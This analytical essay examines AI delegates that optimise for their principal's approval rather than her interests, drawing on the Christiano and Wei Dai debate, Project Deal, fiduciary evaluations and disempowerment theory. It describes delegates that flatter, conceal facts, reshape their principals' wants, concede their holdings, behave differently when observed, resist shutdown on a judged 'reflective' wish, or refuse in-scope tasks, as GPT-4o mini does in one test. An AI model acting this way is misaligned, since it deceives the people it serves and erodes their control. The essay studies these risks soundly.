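Wei Dai argues that declining to take the risk of independence may also have drawbacks for a principal. He was responding to Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and decide later what to do with the influence. Greenblatt's hope that ordinary people could invest as competitively as richer actors depends on something like this assumption.

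Wei Dai objects that people make many mistakes about how to get what they ultimately want, so a delegate that respects these mistakes will do much worse than one that understands its principal's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. It will fall further behind if other AI systems exploit the mistakes. Suppose the tenant's savings grow by 5% a year instead of 7% because her delegate respects her errors about money. After 30 years, she will have about 57% of what she could have had.

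Christiano replied that he meant a delegate should follow broad orders, such as to make its principal money and ensure that she stays in control of the money, rather than narrow ones, such as to start a car company because she has heard that they are profitable. Such a delegate could use any investment strategy its rivals use. It also wouldn't need a full account of her values, because it could get her into a good position first and ask her later what she wanted to do with it.

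Wei Dai suspected that this reply used "short-term preferences" in two senses. In Christiano's earlier essays, the term meant narrow wants, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. A delegate limited to those is fairly safe, because its principal can understand what it does. The second sense is much broader and includes "acquire influence that I can use later." A delegate that pursues this can compete, but its principal may not be able to follow its plans. Christiano answered that the narrow systems in his essays were components for building a more capable one, and that he meant preferences on reflection throughout.

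Christiano had argued that if a person can see that her rivals are gathering more useful resources, her delegate will detect this too and gather such resources for her. Wei Dai's best counterexample is a game of chess against a superhuman program. He can see that his opponent is getting the better position, but this doesn't help him choose better moves. His only hope is to hand every decision to a program of his own that optimizes directly for winning, and to ignore his own views about how to play. Christiano ran out of time for the exchange and didn't answer the chess example there.

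Christiano's reply seems to work for mistakes about how to achieve the principal's goals, if she will let her delegate correct them. It works less well if she insists on understanding each step, since that limits the delegate to plans she can follow. It also doesn't avoid value judgments entirely. More money and influence help with a wide range of goals, but some people would rather not compete for them, and a delegate that assumed they wanted to would be overruling them.

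Wei Dai raised a related problem with delegates that follow what their principal would want on reflection. Such a delegate may resist being switched off if it believes that she would want it to keep running. Christiano granted that developers might want to make systems accept correction in every case, even where people would prefer something else on reflection, because this is more robust. Developers would then be deliberately putting the principal's actual instruction above the delegate's estimate of what she would want on reflection.

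### What courts and doctors manage without a theory

A rule that the off switch always works is a value choice, but it doesn't require a complete theory of human values. Courts and doctors make limited choices like this all the time. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation and get the patient's consent. If a competent adult understands the risks and refuses, the surgeon generally may not operate, even if he thinks she is making a terrible mistake. A court can set aside a will because a nephew isolated his aunt and pressured her into signing it, without deciding who deserved the money. In fiduciary cases, courts similarly consider whether a client knew the material facts, not whether her life went well.

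On this view, step 3 of the argument is true but much less alarming than it sounds. Someone has to judge which approval counts, but they can do so using a few modest standards that people with very different values share. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the similar case of voting. People still hold elections even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet every reasonable condition.

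This answer works very well for concealment. Inventing the contents of a file or leaving out the landlord's hint doesn't serve the principal's interests on any plausible account of them. A developer can therefore penalize both without choosing between the informed-preference, endorsement and objective-list accounts. The same is true of telling the principal that a false belief is correct, at least when someone can check the facts. These faults probably make up a large part of the practical problem.

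It works less well for changes in what people want. A court that suspects undue influence examines a particular will or contract, hears both sides and takes its time. The tenant's delegate may influence her through hundreds of small remarks, none of which would look improper to a judge. Lawyers and doctors developed their standards over many generations of disputes, but hardly anyone has yet gone to court over questions such as how often an AI delegate may praise quick settlements. A developer who builds an odd idea of what is reasonable into a popular model also affects millions of people, while a human adviser with an equally odd idea affects only his own clients.

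Modest standards also don't determine how a fully informed person should choose between things she values. They require a delegate to inform the tenant about her finances, but they don't settle whether she should keep the flat.

### Where paternalism begins

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. Giving the tenant true and relevant information about the flat is not paternalistic, even if she would rather not hear it. If the delegate tells her that the rent would leave her with no savings for an emergency, she can still decide for herself, with more information than before.

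Asking her to sleep on it before she signs is slightly paternalistic, but she can say no. If the delegate refuses to send her acceptance, how much it interferes depends on whether she can easily send it herself. Someone who has let a delegate handle all her letters for ten years may not know how. If it lets the deadline pass and tells her the landlord withdrew the offer, it has taken the decision away from her and deceived her. This would be wrong even if she ended up happier in a cheaper flat and gave the delegate a 9.

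Refusing to help harm other people is a separate matter, because the delegate doesn't have to judge what is good for its principal. A delegate that won't write a threatening letter to its principal's landlord, for example, is protecting the landlord.

Alice's case is harder because she asked for the interference. Her assistant could reduce the conflict by asking her, when she makes the rule, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might require a day's notice. This still favors her preferences when she sets the terms over her later ones, but she sets them knowing that she may change her mind, and the rule can bind her for no more than a day after she gives notice.

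Maskin and Tirole find that officials who don't face elections should have less discretion than those who do. They note that even the American Supreme Court can consider only the cases brought before it and is supposed to follow existing law. In their model, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so a judge with a 70% chance of sharing the voters' aims should be free to change an existing arrangement only if it is worth less than 0.7 to the voters. A delegate that overrides its principal's approval is similarly independent of her, so the same reasoning would also limit it to a short list of interventions that she or the public had agreed to beforehand.

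The delegate should not be allowed to override its principal's decision to replace it. If it makes another mistake, such as wrongly overriding her about a flat, she can dismiss it and choose a different delegate. She loses that means of correction if the delegate can wrongly decide that she is better off keeping it.

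## Measuring service separately from satisfaction

A principal's power to replace her delegate protects her only if she can tell when it serves her badly. Her own satisfaction is a poor guide, and so is the average satisfaction of thousands of customers like her.

Suppose half of the delegates on the market are loyal and half seek approval. A loyal delegate earns a 9 from its principal 70% of the time, since it sometimes has to give her bad news. An approval-seeking one earns a 9 in 90% of cases. If the tenant gives her delegate a 9, the probability that it is loyal is

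0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44,

which is slightly lower than before she rated it. A larger survey would give a more precise average, but nobody could tell from a high average whether delegates were serving people well or only pleasing them. To test that, researchers need to measure something that matters to the principal and that a delegate can't improve by pleasing her, such as the price she paid.

### Project Deal

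Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured both prices and satisfaction. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and a Claude agent to trade personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

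Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and after the study people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

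The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
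| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Each price difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

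A sample of 28 people is too small to show that participants were indifferent. The result would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 20 of them had preferred the same model. If 61% of people really preferred their Opus results, the share Anthropic found, a study of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. And they never had to carry out a deal that Haiku made, because the real market used only Opus.

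Participants in the experiment failed to notice worse service. This isn't evidence that delegates seek approval, because the experiment involved no training on participants' ratings, and Haiku probably got worse deals because it was a weaker negotiator. But a principal who can't tell that her delegate is incompetent is also unlikely to notice if it puts her approval ahead of the price.

The behavior participants could see in their agents was also a poor guide to the results. One person asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so enthusiastically. Others asked for hard bargaining, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid, or on what they received once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

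Prices and deal counts are imperfect measures of service too. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and the purchase counted as a completed deal.

Project Deal also compared models only with each other, so it can't show how far even Opus fell short of the best available deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' results in supply negotiations with the results game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers, given what each side privately knows. This comparison shows whether an agent created value, gave it away to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. Researchers can make the comparison in a simulated market because they set each side's costs, but to make it for the tenant they would need to know her landlord's lowest price.

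### Scoring conduct against a contract

Researchers can also check how a delegate behaves, regardless of the result it gets. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) turns the legal duties of a fiduciary into specific promises and tests whether an agent keeps them. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that expressly accepted such duties. He therefore proposes that companies selling agents write the duties into their contracts with users. A separate file would record what each user has authorized, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers.

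The test has 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and 7 for businesses. Seven rule-based checks cover:

- whether a seller's commission influenced the agent, and whether the agent disclosed it;
- whether the user had a chance to confirm or correct a purchase;
- whether the agent respected a website's machine-readable restrictions;
- whether it put the law ahead of company policy;
- whether it negotiated openly with another party's fiduciary;
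- how much it disclosed;
- whether it picked the loyal option in multiple-choice questions.

A language model also judges whether each response matches what a loyal agent should have done.

Greenwood tried the test on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, with the duties written into its instructions. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all 7 business ones. In the seven consumer failures, the agent declined a task within its scope. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason, although the limits applied only to purchases, not to advice. Greenwood thinks that cautious language about duties led the model to refuse whenever it was unsure. He recommends that developers also state a duty to act and give examples of acting within scope.

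An agent that refuses everything never takes a secret commission, so a loyalty score means little without a measure of useful work. All 47 responses passed the check that the principal had a chance to confirm a purchase, including refusals where there was no purchase to confirm. The agent passed the commission check in all three scenarios where it applied, but three scenarios are far too few to show that it was loyal.

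Greenwood acknowledges other limits. He chose the scenarios to test particular duties, so they don't represent what users normally ask. He tested a model with special instructions, not a finished product, and he did not measure how much the judge's scores vary from run to run. The judge is also a language model, so it may share the faults of the model it is judging. The test doesn't cover whether an agent stays loyal over a long conversation or resists manipulation by outsiders. It also doesn't show whether training on human feedback would override the contract, which is the main worry about a delegate that seeks approval.

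A delegate that optimizes for approval might also do well on these checks by learning what to write. In one scenario, the agent recommended three televisions and passed the commission check, but no check compared those televisions with others on sale.

### Alignment, capability and cooperation

The tenant may pay too much because her delegate pursues a goal other than a low rent, or because it negotiates badly. Her delegate and the landlord's may also fail to find an agreement that suits both sides. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines four measures that separate these problems. In its model, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

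- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability* is how much an agent gets of what it wants, as a share of what it could have got given what the others did.
- *Collective alignment* is how closely the agents' preferences match one another.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents overcome their conflicting aims and secure the gains from cooperation.

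To calculate individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of preferences on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract the average from each list of values and then divide the list by its length, as one would with a vector. Then

alignment = 1 − ½ × the distance between the two lists.

Suppose the tenant cares only about her rent and her delegate cares only about its rating.

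| Lease and message | Value to the tenant | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,150, blunt | 1 | 6 |
| 1,150, pleasant | 1 | 9 |
| 1,250, pleasant | 0 | 9 |
| 1,250, blunt | 0 | 6 |

On the common scale, her values are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the delegate's are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The distance between the lists is √2, so alignment is about 0.29. If the delegate always gets a rating of 9, its capability is 1. Another delegate might aim for the lowest rent but get 1,200, when the best possible rent was 1,150 and the worst 1,250. Its alignment would be 1 and its capability 0.5. A stronger model would help this delegate get a lower rent, but it would give the delegate that seeks high ratings no reason to look for one.

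The calculation depends on where the tenant's values come from. If researchers used her ratings instead of her rent, the two lists would be identical, and the rating-seeking delegate would get a perfect alignment score. Sourbut and colleagues found that capability is much harder to estimate from limited data than alignment, because researchers may never see what an agent could have achieved. But they assumed that the data included the principals' true payoffs, which a satisfaction survey does not provide.

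Even delegates that are fully aligned and capable can produce a poor result together. In an example from the paper, two self-driving cars each value the motorway at 6 and the seafront road at 2, but each loses 3 points if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the seafront road. Both take the motorway and get 3, because switching would give either of them only 2. If one took the seafront road, they would average 4. Assuming the passengers share these values, each car serves its own passenger as well as it can, and testing either car alone would reveal no fault.

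### When a misaligned delegate is worth having

A delegate with a low alignment score may still be worth using. People hire financial advisers despite disliking their fees, because the advisers know more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide when such a trade-off is worthwhile.

Suppose the tenant gets ten offers a year, such as insurance policies and service plans. Five would each leave her 100 better off, and the other five 100 worse off. On her own, she accepts three good offers and two bad ones. Her delegate accepts all five good ones but also accepts three bad ones, because she enjoys hearing about new purchases. Herrmann and colleagues count both bad offers accepted and good offers refused as losses. Her loss is 400 when she decides alone and 300 when she delegates, so she should delegate even though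 the delegate partly seeks her approval. If it accepted all ten offers, her loss would be 500, and she would do better alone.

A delegate may also have greater "reach", meaning that it meets opportunities and dangers that its principal would not. To compare people who face different offers, Herrmann and colleagues use

score = expected loss − expected gain,

where the gain is the value of the good offers accepted, and a lower score is better. As defined in the main text, this score counts a missed good offer twice, once as a loss and once as a missing gain. It is therefore too kind to a delegate that accepts everything. The one that accepts all ten offers would score 0 and the tenant would score 100, although she is 100 better off without it.

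The paper also proves, under some assumptions, that a principal should trust an agent with every kind of decision only if their preferences match almost perfectly. She can accept much more misalignment if she delegates only a particular kind of task. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn which tasks to delegate by repeatedly trying both delegating them and doing them herself, at least when the stakes are low. But she would have to record what each decision was worth to her. If she instead recorded how pleased she was, she would learn to choose the delegate that pleased her most.

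### Swapping delegates on the same task

Researchers can give several delegates the same task, as Anthropic did, and record both the result and the principal's rating. For the lease, they could simulate a landlord and set the lowest rent he would accept. A delegate that earned higher ratings than its rivals but got worse rents might be optimizing for approval. Comparing the same model before and after training on approval, as Wen and colleagues did, would show whether that training was the cause.

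This is cheap in simulation, except for recruiting people to give the ratings. Simulated principals would avoid that cost, but *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports that simulated shoppers chose different products from the people they were imitating and were less satisfied with their choices. Tests with real goods or leases cost more, and only one version of each deal can go ahead.

Swapping delegates shows only how they differ, so it misses any fault they all share. It also can't detect a preference shift, because the researchers decide at the start what counts as a good result.

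### Comparing principals with people who have no delegate

To detect preference shifts, researchers need a randomly assigned comparison group without delegates. Following both groups for months probably makes this the most expensive of the tests. Suppose that within a year, 10% of tenants without a delegate and 15% of tenants with one stop caring about low rent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group, plus extra to allow for dropouts. They would also have to ask the comparison group to go without a useful service for a year.

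The comparison would show that delegates had changed what people want, but not whether the change was bad for them. Some tenants may have good reasons to stop worrying about the rent. The comparison would also miss changes that spread to the unassisted group, for example through friends who use delegates. And once most people have a delegate, the people still willing to live without one may be too unusual to serve as a baseline.

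### Auditing results the principal cannot see

An auditor could pick completed tasks at random and read the full record of each, including the offers the delegate rejected and the messages it left out of its report. If one task in 50 hides a bad result, and the auditor always recognizes bad results, checking 149 tasks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At half an hour per task, this would take about 75 hours.

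The auditor should choose which tasks to review after the delegate has finished them. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents change how they negotiate when their user is present, so a delegate that knows someone is watching may not behave normally. Even a surprise audit misses unrecorded phone calls and any offers the delegate never looked for. To find those offers, someone would have to search the market again.

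Auditors would also need access to the company's records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR studied how people use its models. The groups could publish inconvenient findings, but Anthropic gave them only aggregated results, not the conversations. Aggregates can show how often something happens, if an automated classifier can recognize it. To check a particular lease, an auditor would have to read the message in which the landlord hinted at 1,150. The tenant would have to consent, and people who let a stranger read their correspondence may not be typical of the people delegates serve.

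## Whether approval-seeking delegates give a population real standing

If everyone has a delegate and nearly everyone is pleased with it, the population may have standing, or may only feel that it does. A subscriber who can cancel at any time is able to replace her delegate, but standing also requires being able to contest outcomes and affect them on her own terms. She could switch delegates repeatedly without gaining more say over her rent, her savings or the laws she lives under.

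### The strategy-stealing argument

Christiano's essay on the strategy-stealing assumption gives an argument that people with good delegates would keep their influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from people's, controls the other 1%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources. If each group has AI as capable as the unaligned system, the group can use the same strategy for gaining influence and, by symmetry, should do about as well. People would then end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

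The name comes from game theory. In board games where an extra move never hurts, the player who goes second can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Competition for influence is much messier, with many players all acting at once. The theorems by Jessica Taylor that Christiano draws on cover only special kinds of game, and he treats the symmetry as a crude approximation.

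Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Some have little to do with delegates. For example, people need food and air, so an AI system could threaten them in ways that they can't threaten it. Approval-seeking makes at least five of the other failures more likely:

- Aligning AI may be hard. The argument needs delegates that compete on behalf of their principals, and a delegate that competes for ratings spends some of its principal's resources on something else.
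- People's values may drift. A delegate that gains by changing what its principal wants will push her toward wants that are easy to satisfy.
- People are open to persuasion. An outside system has to get a principal's attention first, but her delegate already has it.
- People may fail to coordinate. Delegates could organize them, but one that seeks approval has little reason to suggest a costly joint effort such as a rent strike.
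- People may care less about the distant future than a rival AI system does. Ratings arrive quickly, so a delegate that seeks them will favor the near future even more than its principal does.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano adds that people might give their resources to some unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time". A principal who hires an approval-seeking delegate fits this description. She still counts among the people who hold the 99%, but she has already handed part of her share to a system with other aims. The delegate also has a reason to encourage her mistakes, which goes further than Wei Dai's fear that a delegate would respect them.

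### What bargaining through delegates could add

The best argument for real standing is that a delegate has to keep earning its principal's approval. She can dismiss it, which she can't do to a judge or a landlord, and rival companies have a motive to tell her what it did badly. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, adds that delegates could give people a say in matters where they have none today. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

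Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbors could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually too expensive, because someone has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier expects AI agents to cut these costs enormously. In one of his examples, a parent's agent charges diesel trucks a high price to enter her street because her child has asthma. A delivery company's agent then works out whether to pay the residents or take another route.

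Krier also imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition as soon as a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and name a single price for accepting the increase. People in a poor neighborhood can rarely organize like this now. On questions that should not depend on money, the agents could negotiate with equal votes for everyone, and public vouchers could pay for the agents of people who can't afford them. He accepts that a state must still enforce contracts, forbid catastrophic risks and decide who starts with which rights. That last decision matters a lot for clean air, since a poor farmer may sell his right to it cheaply just because he needs cash.

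Approval-seeking would weaken such a coalition, but the residents might still be better off with it than with no delegates. Suppose the extra pollution would cost each of the 10,000 residents 100, or 1,000,000 in total, and would earn the factory 900,000. Without delegates, nobody organizes, the factory goes ahead, and each resident loses 100. Loyal delegates would demand 1,000,000, and the factory would drop the plan. Approval-seeking delegates might expect their principals to prefer a payment to news of a failed negotiation, and settle for 800,000. Each resident would then receive 80, for a net loss of 20.

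She is 80 better off than with no delegate and 20 worse off than with a loyal one. If she doesn't know how much harm the pollution will do, she will probably be grateful. Her gain is real, and she has some real standing, because the factory had to pay her. But the price was not on her own terms, since she would have refused it if she had known what she was giving up.

### Which delegates a market would select

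Krier relies mainly on competition to keep delegates loyal. He argues that when switching agents is very easy, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". He concedes that showing whether an agent is aligned to its user is the hardest part, but expects markets to handle it fairly well because nobody wants an agent that games its objective.

Few people would choose a delegate described as optimizing their approval instead of their interests. They may still choose one that pleases them, since users tend to prefer flattering systems. They may also not notice the harm, as participants in Anthropic's Project Deal did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices.

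Competition could reduce the share of loyal delegates even if every principal chooses sensibly given what they can see. Suppose that half of all delegates are loyal and half seek approval. Each round, 15% of the principals with loyal delegates switch because they are displeased by bad news, while only 10% of those with approval-seeking delegates switch. Everyone who switches picks a new delegate in proportion to each kind's current market share. After 50 rounds, loyal delegates have fallen from half of the market to about 7%.

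The same market raises the share of loyal delegates to about 93% if, each round, another 10% of the principals with approval-seeking delegates find out what their delegates gave up and leave. Krier's argument is therefore sound where principals discover bad service quickly, but where they don't, the market favors approval-seeking delegates.

Rival companies could speed up discovery, because they gain customers by showing that another company's delegate overpaid. But they would need access to the records, and a rival that also seeks approval may tell a principal she was cheated whether or not it is true. Sharma and colleagues' data give no sign that the problem is going away by itself. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who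 leaves ratings may have changed.

Competition also needs delegates that differ. *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that companies will design agents and make money from them, and that the results depend on whether agents work inside one platform or across several. If one company supplies most delegates in a city, a flaw in its training affects most leases. The tenant could once have discovered that she was overpaying by comparing her rent with a neighbor's 1,150. If his delegate comes from the same company, he probably pays 1,250 too, and the comparison will lead her to think her rent is fair.

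### Losing 2% a round

The damage can grow large before anyone objects. Suppose people hold 99% of all resources, as in Christiano's argument, and in each round their delegates concede 2% of what their principals still hold. The concessions go to systems that don't serve people. In every round, each delegate reports success and 90% of principals approve.

After n rounds, people hold 0.98ⁿ of what they started with, which is about 36% after 50 rounds. Because they started with nearly everything, their share of all resources is then also about 36%. They lose their majority in round 34.

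The 10% of principals who disapprove in a given round can dismiss their delegates. Over 50 rounds, the average principal does this five times. But she does it for reasons she can see, such as a late reply or a curt message, never because of the concessions, and her next delegate also concedes 2%.

Economic growth would make the loss harder to notice. If total resources grow by 3% a round, people's holdings still grow by about 0.9% a round after the concessions, so a delegate could truthfully report a gain every round. After 50 rounds, people would have roughly 60% more than they started with, while the total would be more than four times as large.

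These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much real delegates concede. But in this example, how much people keep depends heavily on how likely they are to notice the concessions. If each principal had a 10% chance per round of noticing and switching permanently to a loyal delegate, people would keep about 83% of their original holdings on average. With a 2% chance, they would keep about 56%.

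### What contentment shows

Philosophers and political theorists asked what people's satisfaction proves long before anyone proposed AI delegates. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin separates symbolic from substantive representation. Whether a king symbolizes a nation depends only on whether people accept him as its symbol, and he can win that acceptance by influencing their feelings, without doing anything for them. Substantive representation means acting in people's interests and responding to them, and it requires that they remain able to act and judge for themselves.

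An approval rate of 90% is good evidence of symbolic representation, which consists of being accepted by the people represented, but only weak evidence of substantive representation. Pitkin thinks something has probably gone wrong if representatives are constantly at odds with the people they represent, so approval is some evidence. But she allows representatives to go against people's wishes if they can explain why this serves those people's interests. A delegate that avoids every disagreement never has to give such an explanation, so its principal never gets to assess one.

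Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), looks at the party that benefits from people's contentment. Someone can have power by winning open disputes or by keeping issues from coming up for decision. Lukes adds that someone can also have power over others by shaping what they want, so that they have no grievance to raise. He discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company hardly had to act, because its reputation was enough to keep people from raising the matter.

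On this view, the tenant who has learned to love quick settlements may be satisfied because of her delegate's power over her. To tell such cases from ordinary contentment, Lukes suggests looking at what people want when the power over them weakens. Here, that would mean seeing what principals ask for after some months without a delegate. Critics object that comparing people's wants with their real interests, as Lukes does, lets an observer overrule what people say about their own lives.

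Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) warns against assuming that someone must have arranged people's contentment. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, though nobody manipulated him and he doesn't notice the change. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, and he criticizes Lukes for concluding too easily that rulers cause resignation from the fact that they benefit from it. If no delegate ever gets a rent below 1,250, tenants may stop wanting a lower one even if every delegate is neutral about rents.

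Elster also offers a partial test. If a person is free to have something and still doesn't want it, necessity can't have shaped her preference. A researcher could offer contented tenants a real lease at 1,150 after slower bargaining. Tenants who accepted would have only given up hope of getting such a lease. Those who refused would not have adapted to a lack of options, although their delegates might still have talked them out of wanting it.

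Philip Pettit is more demanding. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit adds that if freedom only meant being left alone, a slave could become freer by flattering his master into leaving him alone. He thinks this is absurd, since the master has as much power as before.

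An approval-seeking delegate flatters its principal as a servant would, which can make her feel in charge. The flattery does show that the company behind the delegate wants her subscription, but the company still controls what the delegate does on her behalf. If it could have the delegate start conceding 2% tomorrow without her being able to notice or stop it, then on Pettit's view the company dominates her today, even if the delegate is now perfectly loyal. To end that domination, she would need rights against the company that she could actually use.

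### How reliance turns into power

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns Pettit's idea into a mathematical model. An adviser can only send messages, so its advice seems harmless because the person can always ignore it. But the share of her decisions in which she simply follows the advice, called ε, can grow with use:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Flattering and engaging messages have a high η. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.01 in every round, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice in about 59% of her decisions after 20 rounds.

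Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says, which reflects Pettit's concern with what another party could do at will. If a good decision is worth 1 and a bad one 0, someone who follows advice 59% of the time can guarantee herself only 0.41. She loses this power even if the adviser is helpful, because the measure is based on the worst messages the adviser could send.

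An adviser rewarded for approval in each round must choose between answering well now and building reliance for later. Oberman proves that it will build reliance if it is patient enough. In his worked example, building reliance is never part of the adviser's best strategy in 15-round sessions, but it is in 16-round sessions. A safety test that measured influence once, at the start, would miss the difference. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but a personal delegate that kept forgetting its principal would be much less useful.

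The model leaves out changes in what the person wants and people who use advice to form their own plans, as a driver might when an odd route makes her suspect a traffic jam. It therefore probably overstates how much power a thoughtful user loses.

Oberman illustrates reliance with a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone. Sharma and colleagues consider a similar case, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and don't count it as disempowering because she still sees the world accurately and acts on her own values. Both views are reasonable, because they concern different dangers. The driver loses nothing while the directions are good, but she can no longer check them or manage without them, and a principal needs both abilities to dismiss a delegate.

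### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they depend on people. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. States funded by oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would be similar.

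Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. They warn that apparent prosperity could hide the relative kind. The population whose holdings grew by 60% while its share fell to 36% is an example of relative disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that advocate for people "with high fidelity" among the possible remedies. Such delegates could follow a fast market or a thousand-page bill, which would help people influence institutions deliberately, but they would not make people's labor necessary again. Approval-seeking would also weaken this deliberate influence, because a voter whose delegate tells her that her views prevailed has less reason to protest. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving individuals more influence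 over the state would not be enough, since it would leave the state more exposed to whatever is shaping their culture.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair objection to forecasts of a fully automated society, but it is less of a problem for the loss of 2% a round, which requires only 50 rounds with the same delegates and no further progress in AI.

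*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. On this account, delegation becomes an existential danger only if people permanently lose that ability. Most harms from approval-seeking are less serious than this. A population that discovered its losses in round 20 could still dismiss every delegate and would have about two thirds of its holdings left.

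*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The paper also reports three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales identified: AI systems might actively dominate people, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. An approval-seeking delegate does not have to dominate anyone, but it undermines its principal's power when it concedes the principal's holdings. If most people have such delegates, the delegates' combined choices could play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

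Krier and Kulveit et al. both want delegates that represent people faithfully, but they disagree about whether ordinary incentives will produce them. Krier thinks customers will reward loyalty. Kulveit et al. expect competition to favor whatever gains influence, and they think good institutions depend on conditions that AI may remove. As in the market example, the answer probably depends on how soon customers discover bad service. This favors Kulveit et al. on matters such as pensions and legislation, where bad service is slow to show.

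### When approval works as leverage

A principal's approval gives her leverage if her delegate's maker would lose more by betraying her than it would gain. Suppose the maker earns 10 per round from each customer. A loyal delegate loses 15% of its customers each round, so the average customer stays for 6.7 rounds and brings in 67. An approval-seeking delegate loses only 10%, and its maker earns another 2 per customer each round from the parties it makes concessions to, so the average customer brings in 120. Loyalty is more profitable only if more than an additional 8% of customers discover the betrayal and leave each round.

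How often they find out depends on sources other than the delegate. An auditor, a regulator or a friend with a different provider can tell the tenant what she can't learn from the delegate's report. The information also has to reach her while she can still act on it. If she hears about the landlord's hint after signing a ten-year lease, dismissing her delegate won't lower her rent.

She also needs a better provider to switch to. If every provider trains its delegates on the same kind of ratings, her threat to leave only makes them compete harder to please her. And she has to be able to leave, which is difficult if the company holds ten years of her correspondence or if she no longer knows how to write to her landlord herself. A right to take her records would help with the first problem, and handling an occasional lease renewal on her own would help with the second.

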